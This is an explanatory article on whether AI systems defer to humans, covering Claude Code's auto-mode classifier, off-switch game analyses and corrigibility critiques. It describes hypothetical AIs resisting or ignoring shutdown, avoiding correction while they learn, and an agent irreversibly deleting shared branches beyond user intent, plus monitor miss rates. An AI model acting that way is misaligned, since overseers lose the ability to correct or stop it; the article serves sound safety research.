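# Can AI systems recognise conflicts with human values, and how much error can deferral to humans tolerate?

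## What is a deferral-based design, and what counts as a conflict with human values?

An AI system with a deferral-based design hands some decisions to a human instead of acting on its own judgement. It usually does this when there is a conflict, meaning that the relevant people would reject the system's next action or its goal if they understood it. Software companies already ship simple versions of this design in programs that write code and run commands. Researchers have proposed more ambitious versions for systems that could one day cause irreversible damage. Some papers call deferral "escalation".

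Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that reads a programmer's files and runs commands for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from an internal log of incidents, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Some branches exist only on the user's own machine, while others are on a server that colleagues also use. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The wording of the request allowed this but was vague. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

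Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to stop such commands without asking the user about every step. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on several subscription plans in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, and blocks the command if it goes beyond what the user authorised. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. The program requires a human decision only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Auto mode therefore combines blocking with deferral. A purer deferral-based design would have asked the user about the branch deletion immediately.

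### The four steps

Here the conflict is that the deletion goes further than the user wanted. Deferral protects against it only if three steps succeed. First, a detector must flag the conflict. The detector may be the acting model itself, a second model (as in auto mode), or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the acting model's internal states. Second, the system must defer to a human reviewer while the decision can still matter. Third, the reviewer must judge the case correctly. If any step fails, the branches are deleted.

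Deferring is easy when the pending action is a deletion, since the branches can wait, but it is harder when circumstances keep changing in the meantime. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI might cause human extinction and how to prevent it, point out that a system in charge of a car or an aircraft cannot safely just stop. It has to reach a state from which a human can take over, and allow for human reaction time. They also worry that reviewers could be given a selection of the hardest cases, because the situations that confuse a system enough to make it defer may be too complex for people to reason about, or may be ones in which human biases are strong.

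Since the steps come one after another, their success rates multiply:

share of conflicts stopped = (share noticed) × (share of those handed over in time) × (share of those the reviewer stops)

In a hypothetical design, a detector notices 80 of 100 conflicts, the system hands over 90% of those in time, and the reviewer stops half of what arrives, so the design stops 36 conflicts. A perfect detector would raise that only to 45, because the reviewer would still miss half of the cases that arrive. Multiplying the rates works only if each rate is measured on the cases that got through the step before. A reviewer who does well on a random sample may do worse on the cases a detector passes on. The steps also affect each other in practice, since a detector that flags too much can make reviewers less careful. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because users who had to approve every command stopped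 paying attention and accepted 93% of the requests.

### Three kinds of conflict

Whether an action conflicts with what people want depends on what "want" means. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might serve, four of which matter most here. Instructions are the literal words of the request, and "old branches" includes branches on the server. Intent is what the user meant by those words, which may have been only the local branches. Interests are what is objectively good for the user, such as keeping a copy of unfinished work they have forgotten about. Values are what the agent morally ought to do, as a person or a society sees it, so the effect on colleagues whose work is on the server also counts.

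An agent that reads a user's intent perfectly may still do what others would reject, because the user can intend something harmful or ill-informed. Serving the user's interests can also conflict with human values. As Gabriel notes, stealing may be in a person's interest even if they are not entitled to do it. We therefore can't evaluate a detector until we specify what it should detect, and human values are hard to specify. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's own definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes counting as values only the criteria for making choices that people hold for their own sake, not as a means to something else. This definition is more precise, but it leaves open whose criteria count.

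With these targets in hand, it is possible to separate three kinds of conflict that discussions of deferral often run together.

The branch deletion is an unintended action. Such actions can result from overeagerness, an honest mistake about how far a command reaches, or an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page. In each case the user knows whether they want the action, and one question would usually settle it, which makes these cases fairly easy to test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine chores, including branch cleanup, and used rules to set which targets each request authorised and which had to survive. The detector has to compare a command with what the user consented to, which is different from spotting danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised that the command was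 dangerous but misjudged whether something the user said earlier authorised it.

Suppose instead that a hospital asks an agent to order a waiting list. One ordering gives priority to the patients who are worst off, and another produces the most health overall. Even if everyone involved understands the choice and the hospital intends exactly what the agent proposes, people will still object. This is a value disagreement. Gabriel assumes that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value, and he concludes that the task is to find fair principles they can accept despite their differences, rather than to identify the true moral theory and install it. This is awkward for a deferral-based design, because a reviewer asked about the waiting list gives an opinion, whereas the user asked about branches supplies a fact. By choosing the reviewer, the designers have already decided whose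 opinion counts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the underlying question of whether a system should consider only its user or other people as well. Where people disagree, a detector can at best report the disagreement, but many moral questions will not split a panel, and Gabriel also thinks that most people agree on the core elements of well-being.

A wrong objective is a different problem, because the system uses that objective to assess its own actions. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a deliberately oversimplified example. Programmers build an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. They leave it uncertain about what satisfies people, and assume that if it behaves alarmingly they can tell it that they are dissatisfied. But the agent has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist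 anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging. It is uncertain only about how to maximise satisfaction. A check that scored the agent's actions by this objective would find no conflict with human values.

A second, separate detector solves this problem only if its designers did not build the same mistake into it. Separation also has a drawback, known from work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) sort the components that decide when to decline by how much they share with the model that makes the predictions. Because a fully separate component shares nothing with that model, it often cannot use information about where the model goes wrong.

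An agent that detects a conflict with human values may still not defer to humans. Soares and colleagues argue that even if an agent discovers that its programmers intended a different goal, switching to that goal still scores badly by its current one. By default, the agent therefore has an incentive to prevent the change.

Engineers have a reasonable case for ignoring these distinctions. Anthropic lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, among the causes of dangerous actions, and observes that the defence is to block the action whatever the cause. A rule against deleting shared branches, for example, works regardless of why the agent tried to delete one. But such a rule helps against a wrong objective only when the objective leads to an action that somebody thought to forbid. Anthropic says that it tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it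 had examples.

### Measuring the errors

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The counts below come from the branch-cleanup part of Ji and colleagues' test, in which Claude Code attempted 32 actions that changed something.

| | Detector blocks the action | Detector allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | Caught: 5 | Missed: 17 |
| Harmless case | False alarm: 2 | Correctly allowed: 8 |

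The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of real conflicts that the detector lets through, here 17 of 22, or 77%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all cases the detector sees that are real conflicts, here 22 of 32, or 69%. The catch rate is the share of real conflicts shown to the reviewer that the reviewer stops. It isn't in the table because it measures the reviewer, not the detector. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

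The base rate is 69% because Ji and colleagues designed the test to be full of traps. Most actions in ordinary work are harmless, so a flag there is less likely to mark a real conflict, even if the detector is just as good. In the table, five of the seven flags mark real conflicts. If only one action in a thousand were a conflict, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give nearly 900 false alarms for every conflict caught.

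An error rate measured in one setting is also a poor guide to the rate in another. Ji and colleagues found a miss rate of 81% across their four chores, while Anthropic had reported 17% for the same product on 52 real cases. Ji and colleagues do not consider the two figures contradictory. Their test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than a third of the agent's actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Both figures concern unintended actions. Since the miss rate can vary this much within one kind of conflict, there is little reason to expect it to hold for another.

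Somebody also has to decide which row of the table each case belongs in, and more testing of the same sort would not remove this difficulty. It is manageable for unintended actions. Ji and colleagues had a language model apply their fixed rules, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. For value disagreements, the row depends on who does the labelling, so two panels can give the same detector quite different miss rates, even when both are calculated honestly. The problem is worse when the objective is wrong. If the testers work from the same mistaken specification as the system, they will record its conflicts as harmless cases correctly allowed, and the measured miss rate could be zero while the real one was close to 100%.

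### Origins

The oldest part of the idea comes from machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each outcome, including rejection, where the machine declines to name the character, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues traces the later growth of this "reject option", including its use to pass difficult cases to a human expert. Work on the reject option generally assumes that correct answers exist and that the model may fail to learn them. Soares and colleagues instead assumed that the goal programmers write down is itself "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". Their paper, released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in October 2014 and presented at a workshop the following January, introduced the term corrigibility for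 a system that tolerates or assists correction. Such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems. They found no design that met all their requirements. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) then showed that a robot uncertain about its true objective can have reason to leave its off switch working. In 2020, Critch and Krueger made deference a separate research direction and included decisions where the system may understand better than people what is right or what they will later prefer. They compared this to a doctor who is confident that a patient needs a sedative and expects the patient to refuse, but must ask anyway. They also warned that deference can go too far, since many people could suffer or die if the system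 running a city's electrical grid defers to one person's decision to shut it down.

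## Why would an AI defer when it thinks it knows better?

The agent that Soares and colleagues described resists correction because its goal is fixed. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead describes a robot whose goal is to give a human whatever the human wants, but which is unsure what that is. It treats the human's decision to stop it as evidence of what the human wants. This robot can have reason to let the human decide even when it is fairly confident in its own plan. How strong that reason is depends on what the robot believes about the plan and about the human's judgement.

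### The game

The robot is considering a single action that would be worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first.

| Robot's choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The robot bypasses the human and takes the action | E[U] |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
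| Wait | The robot proposes the action, and the human allows it or switches the robot off | Depends on the human |

E[U] is the average of U, weighted by the robot's probabilities. A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting keeps all the possible gains and replaces every possible loss with zero. Its value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

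E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting for a perfectly rational human is therefore at least as good as either of the other two options. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the coding agent from the branch-cleanup case values the deletion at +10 if the user wanted it and −20 if not, and sees a 60% chance that the user wanted it. On average, deleting is worth −2, doing nothing 0 and asking 6. If the agent is 95% sure, deleting is worth 8.5 and asking 9.5, so asking is still better, but by 1 point instead of 6. At 100% the advantage is zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer asking to deleting.

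This argument works only if the human's decision carries information about U. If the robot believes the human is equally likely to stop a good action as a bad one, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. Asking the human must also have no downside. Under these conditions, the robot has reason to defer as long as it has not ruled out a conflict, even if it has not recognised one.

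### What human error does

Real reviewers make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the human gets the decision wrong, either by approving a bad action or by stopping a good one. For the agent that is 60% sure, waiting is now worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

The first agent's best alternative to asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so it asks as long as e is below about 43%. For the agent that is 95% sure, asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Its best alternative is to go ahead, which is worth 8.5, so it asks only if e is below about 9.5%. If the human decides wrongly one time in five, the first agent therefore asks, while the second goes ahead without asking.

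The same calculation works for any beliefs. Let G be the expected gain (the chance that the action is good times its average benefit), L the expected loss, and e the human's error rate. Asking the human has an expected value of G − (G + L)e, and the agent asks as long as e is below the smaller of G and L, divided by G + L. This limit is never above 50%.

| Agent's belief | G | L | Best choice without asking | Asks if e is below |
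|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 6 | 8 | Do nothing | 43% |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | 9.5 | 1 | Act | 9.5% |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −200 | 9.5 | 10 | Do nothing | 49% |

The first two rows show that a more confident agent tolerates less human error before it stops deferring. But the third row shows that an agent can be 95% sure its action is good and still defer to a very unreliable human, provided it recognises how bad the outcome would be in the remaining 5% of cases. An agent stops deferring when it calculates a small expected loss from acting, which it can do by underestimating either the chance of harm or its size.

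Once the human is fallible, deferral depends on detection again, because the agent must think a conflict likely enough to make asking worthwhile. With payoffs of +10 and −20 and a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, the agent goes ahead without asking if it puts the chance of a conflict below about 5%, does nothing above about 82%, and asks in between. If the reviewer errs 20% of the time, the lower limit rises to 11%.

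These probabilities are the agent's own, and they may be wrong. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wanted the deletion, but the agent believes it is 95%, and the reviewer errs one time in five. The agent calculates that deleting is worth 8.5 and asking 7.4, so it deletes. At the true 60%, deleting is worth −2 and asking 3.2. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. But making the agent as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

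Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues did not use a constant error rate. They assumed that a person's mistakes become rarer as more depends on the decision, and that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × (how strongly the human's approval responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

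The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second with how much it expects to lose from a needless correction. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler pressing an off switch would be little evidence that the car is driving badly, so nobody would want the car to defer.

The bell curve and this particular pattern of mistakes turn out to be unnecessary. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and show that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. In the notation above,

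value of waiting = G × (1 − rate of stopping good actions) − L × (rate of approving bad ones)

(The formula printed in their theorem has the human's success rate in the last term, but their proof uses the error rate, which is what the argument requires.)

A confident agent would act if it didn't ask a human first, so asking helps when the human stops a bad action and hurts when the human mistakenly stops a good one. Suppose the agent that is 95% sure faced a reviewer who caught 13.6% of bad actions, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers. It would still have reason to ask as long as the reviewer wrongly stopped fewer than about 1.4% of good actions. An incentive to defer therefore doesn't show that deferral is working, because an agent can have reason to keep asking a reviewer who approves almost everything, including most of the bad actions.

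Wängberg and colleagues obtained their result by treating an error-prone human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this is artificial, since people who make mistakes are not trying to make themselves worse off. The objection is fair as psychology, but it makes little difference to the robot's decision. A human with only two options can err only by choosing the worse one, so all that matters is how often that happens.

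### When the human and the AI know different things

The human in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth, unlike a programmer who has not read the code an agent is about to run. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side private information and find that an AI may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

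In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on just one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
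|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user can rely only on the version number. She refuses on 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the pair average 1 point. They do better, averaging 1.75 points, if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code can at worst fail harmlessly, while the newer code can crash the computer. Because the AI asks only about the newer code, the user can infer from a request which code she is dealing with.

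The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the AI may defer less as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, in which the user at first sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. The best policy is then for the AI always to ask, and the average payoff is 1. When the user can see the full version number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The better-informed user can judge the risky code more finely, and the pair benefit most from this if the AI asks only about that code. Letting the AI send messages can have the same effect. In some games, one additional possible message takes the AI from always asking to almost never asking,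 although an AI that can tell the human everything it knows can always defer.

The AI skips the question only when skipping it gives the human a higher payoff, but there is still a reason to want deference. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what the person cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff need not be the one the person would want. They concede that they do not know how often games like theirs arise in practice, but their results show that giving reviewers more information does not by itself guarantee that an AI will defer more.

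A different failure occurs when asking carries a penalty and the human does not take a request as a warning. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that has sensed that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator cannot see. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, and values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840. She therefore expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot knows that the stack will probably fall, but because asking carries a penalty of 100 and it expects no correction, it goes ahead without asking.

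In this case, the robot has detected the danger and shares the operator's goals. The problem comes partly from the rules, since Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, whereas the robot in the original game could also switch itself off. It also comes from how the operator interprets the request. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will stop it, and the pair will be 96 points better off on average than if the robot always went ahead. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. A detector with many false alarms would therefore do harm here. Over repeated rounds, the operator may also come to distrust the robot's proposals, either because she sees stacks fall or because the robot keeps asking until she takes notice.

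Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case but derives deference differently. Its agent learns from rewards when to ask and when to proceed, and has no built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot a set of beliefs, whereas Benavoli and colleagues have theirs learn them. The robot estimates the human's tastes from a list of comparisons the human sends, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. Some comparisons are wrong because the human cannot reliably tell similar options apart. The robot then has a new recipe that could replace the best one the human knows, and it can impose the recipe, drop it, or propose it and wait for the human's response.

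A robot with no uncertainty provably never does best by deferring to a fallible human. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, since the robot must still weigh it against the human's errors. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Robots using three other methods, all of which tracked uncertainty, did defer and made similar decisions. A rough estimate of uncertainty therefore seems much better than none. If messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will not defer even to a perfectly rational human.

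So far every outcome has had a single value, and any two could be compared, but people's preferences are not always like that. Benavoli and colleagues consider a human who cannot say which of two similar options is better and accepts both. The value of deferring is then a pair of numbers, and the robot needs a rule for comparing a pair with a single number. With the same beliefs, the robot may act alone if the rule uses the worse number in the pair and defer if it uses the better one.

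The paper also considers a human with several conflicting goals, like those behind the two orderings of the hospital's waiting list. If this human is rational, an uncertain robot never finds an option that beats deferring on every goal. But deferring may not beat the other options either, in which case the theory doesn't determine what the robot should do. The paper conjectures that such a robot would defer more often, because several goals are harder to learn than one, but does not prove it. The off-switch game therefore gives a weaker reason to defer over value disagreements than over unintended actions, and designers would have to add a rule for breaking ties.

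### Is deference guaranteed?

Stuart Russell, who helped devise the original game, has presented it as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth disputes how widely the proof applies. His two main objections concern whether an AI would want the information that asking provides and whether that information would be accurate.

The first concerns a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, and the argument for waiting is closely related. But the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something, because evidence can mislead. And no physical machine can be certain that it will always update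 correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable for large problems. One could reply that designers should not build agents with unusual attitudes to risk, but Neth answers that many people have such attitudes and may want an AI that acts for them to share them. The point about updating is harder to avoid, but it shows only that the agent would refuse information in some situations, not that these situations are common.

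Neth's other objection is more damaging, and it doesn't depend on an unusual agent. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. If Alice's answers are always accurate, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40. But Alice might be misheard, lie or deceive herself, and if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. The formula from the earlier examples gives the same limit, since G is 40.5 and L is only 0.5. In a milder version with a range of −40 to 60, the limit would be about 31%.

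The hotel example also shows that deferring is different from listening. Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time. If Rob could still decide for itself after hearing her answer, it would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring means giving up that choice, and Good's theorem provides no argument for doing so.

Defenders of the game can reply that Rob is right to book if Alice's answers are unreliable and Rob has good reason for its confidence. Neth accepts this when Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, and they now have to give the AI sensible beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. Designers could instead program the AI to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but that would give it a false picture of people, which would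 handicap it in many tasks and can itself cause deference to fail. Defenders might also hope that failures will be rare. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. He adds that nobody has shown that failures would be rare, and that people often give misleading signals about what they want.

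These papers disagree less about the mathematics than they seem to. *The Off-Switch Game* claims an incentive to defer only if the human is not too irrational, and proves that a robot with no doubts defers only to a human who makes no mistakes. Neth's conclusion counts against a guarantee of deference, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that well-founded uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer, and that the reason is strongest when a serious loss is at stake. An AI that gave proper weight to the harm of an orange sky would ask even a very unreliable human. Neth worries about an AI that gives that harm too little weight, and the game does not protect against this. A guarantee may be possible by other means. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from a version of Garber and colleagues' game and specifies a small set of utilities that make the agent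 corrigible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out two conditions that an agent must still meet if its deference relies on uncertainty. Its uncertainty about its objective must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and it must treat human interventions as reasonably rational signals of that objective. The agent cannot check either condition by calculating its best move, because the calculation takes its beliefs about human preferences and human error as given.

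## What if the AI's model of human values is wrong?

A household robot is carrying a cup, and its owner keeps pushing its arm down because she wants it to hold cups close to the table. The robot's designers gave it a list of things the owner might care about, but distance from the table isn't on it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this example to illustrate how a robot may be very unsure how much each item on its list matters and still assume that one of its hypotheses is correct.

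The off-switch argument gives a robot a reason to defer only if the robot thinks its action might be bad for the human, so it doesn't help here. A robot that follows the rules of probability multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts what the robot sees. A hypothesis that the designers left out starts at zero and stays there whatever the robot sees. If all the other hypotheses are wrong, more evidence can still make the robot more confident in the one that fits best. A system that looks for conflicts by consulting its own model of human values therefore cannot find a conflict over something the model omits, and it treats people's objections as mistakes.

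### Missing and extra features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in simulations. At each step a human orders a robot to take one of 10 actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has a score on each of 10 features, and its value is the sum of those scores, weighted by how much the human cares about each feature. The human knows these weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders.

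The human is "noisily rational", meaning they are more likely to order better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value/β), where a higher β means more mistakes. Milli and colleagues set β to 2, so the human is about 2.7 times as likely to order an action as one worth 2 points less.

They tracked obedience, which is the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage, which is how much more value the robot's own choice produces, on average, than following the order would. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. If the robot's model is right and it acts on the average of its beliefs about the weights, its advantage is never negative, and it obeys every order only if the human never errs. As it learns, it comes to obey an order only when the order is the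 best available action. A more error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot, but has to wait longer, because noisy orders reveal less about the weights.

These results change when the robot has the wrong list of features. A robot with missing features is less obedient than it should be, and its advantage can turn negative, which means the human would be better off with a robot that simply obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features is more obedient than it would be with the right list, but it still eventually reaches the maximum advantage.

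Suppose a self-driving car rates routes only on speed and smoothness, and the three available routes score −1, 0 and +1 on both. No set of weights makes the middle-scoring route the single best choice. If the passenger orders it because it avoids a school, the car treats her order as a mistake and overrules it. If the car also rated routes on whether they pass a school, it could account for the order. Even an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the road signs, might lead the car to obey by giving it a wrong explanation for the order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

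### A test for missing features

An order that the robot cannot explain with any weights is also a warning that its model may be wrong, and Milli and colleagues built a test on such orders. The test relies on the robot estimating the weights by maximum likelihood, which means picking the weights that make the orders so far as probable as possible. After a single order, these weights make the ordered action the best one, if any weights can. The robot therefore obeys its first order whenever it can explain it. A robot that starts with beliefs about the weights may disobey a first order it can explain, because those beliefs can outweigh a single order.

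The test has four steps:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. It treats each of the ten as if it were the first order it had ever received, fits weights to that order alone, and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action.
3. It calculates the share of the ten orders that pass this check.
4. If the share is below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number chosen by the designers, the robot goes on obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts acting on the weights it has estimated from all the orders.

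With ten orders and an ε below 0.1, a single inexplicable order is enough to keep the robot obedient. (The paper says the share should be near one if "undominated" orders are rare, but the argument works only if dominated orders, like the one for the middle route, are rare.) In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with a full list did equally well either way.

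But the test only catches orders that no set of weights can explain, and a robot that lacks an important feature may never receive such an order. In the simulated setting, a robot missing one of the ten features would pass. To make an action the best of ten, the weights must satisfy nine inequalities, and nine adjustable weights can almost always do that. The advice to add features therefore weakens the test, because a robot with more features can explain more orders, whether or not its explanations are correct.

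Bobu and colleagues encountered the same trade-off with real people. Their robot simultaneously estimates what a person wants and how rational she seems. If her behaviour looks random under every hypothesis about what she wants, the robot infers that its model is missing something. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, which the robot's model included, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't include, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation.

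From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. When the robot saw one of these paths, it was confident that the laptop was what mattered. It became less confident when it combined all twelve demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues accept that this confusion will be more common with richer models, and that a robot will need much more human input to resolve it. More input helps because a wrong hypothesis may explain each demonstration separately but not all of them together.

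More data does not fix every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a critique of the approach behind the off-switch game, describes a hypothetical AI that represents a good action and a bad action as the same action. The human keeps ordering the good action. The AI predicts every order perfectly, passes the test of Milli and colleagues, and from then on always takes the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

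### An error in the reward formula

In Carey's main scenario, a programming error leaves the AI's uncertainty intact. The AI can carry out a plan or choose a safe alternative. The plan's value depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ. The plan's true value is 2 − 52θ, but there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI believes the value is 2 + 52θ.

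| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the plan | 2 | −50 |
| Value of the plan according to the faulty AI | 2 | 54 |
| Safe alternative | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

An AI with the right formula listens to the human because it can infer from her order whether the plan is good or disastrous. The faulty AI is just as uncertain about θ, but it prefers the plan in both cases, so no order can change its decision. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty AI values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or 54. It treats the shutdown order as one of the rare mistakes it expects from people.

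The human loses 50 points when the AI is faulty and θ = 1, which happens 5% of the time and lowers her average by 2.5 points. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so her average is negative whatever she orders, and she would do better not to use the AI.

If the programmers instead force the AI to shut down when told to, the human can order the safe alternative and press the button if the AI starts on the plan anyway. This gives her 1 point in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.9. But the fix fails if the AI can find a way to reach its goal that disables the button, because the faulty version will take it. Rewarding the AI for shutting down is no better, since a large enough reward makes the correct version shut down too. Carey also tries a reward exactly equal to what the AI would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button leaves the AI slightly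 worse off, but fails if it brings any benefit.

Carey chose these numbers as an illustration, so they show that an error can remove the AI's incentive to obey, but not how often this would happen. They don't contradict the proof that autonomy never does harm on average, because that proof assumes the AI's beliefs are right. But people need a shutdown button most when such assumptions have failed. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

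### Fully updated deference

An AI's reason to defer to people may be temporary even if its programming contains no errors. The AI is meant to defer because people know something about its proper goal that it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that the AI could learn this from them and would then have no reason to defer. He calls this the *Problem of fully updated deference*.

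Suppose an AI considers three accounts of what people want equally likely, and believes that people act on the correct one, though less capably than it could. If the AI acts on the correct account, the result is worth 100. Acting on a wrong one is worth 0, and leaving matters to people is worth 60. If the AI has to decide now, acting on a guess has an expected value of about 33, which is less than 60, so it lets people shut it down. But if it can first watch people until it knows which account is correct, it can expect nearly 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason from the start to avoid being shut down while it learns. In the notation of the off-switch game, learning reduces L, the expected loss from acting without asking. As L approaches zero, so does the rate of human error the AI will tolerate.

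If one of the three accounts is correct, this may be a good outcome, since the AI does what people want. The danger is that all three are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask people about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips, and once it has learned the colour it has no reason to consult them at all.

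Yudkowsky considers two ways to keep the AI uncertain. Designers could make it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about its proper goal, but then it would have no reason to defer to humans. They could also give it doubts that no observation can settle. But it would eventually conclude that it had learned all it could, average the remaining possibilities and pursue that average like any fixed goal.

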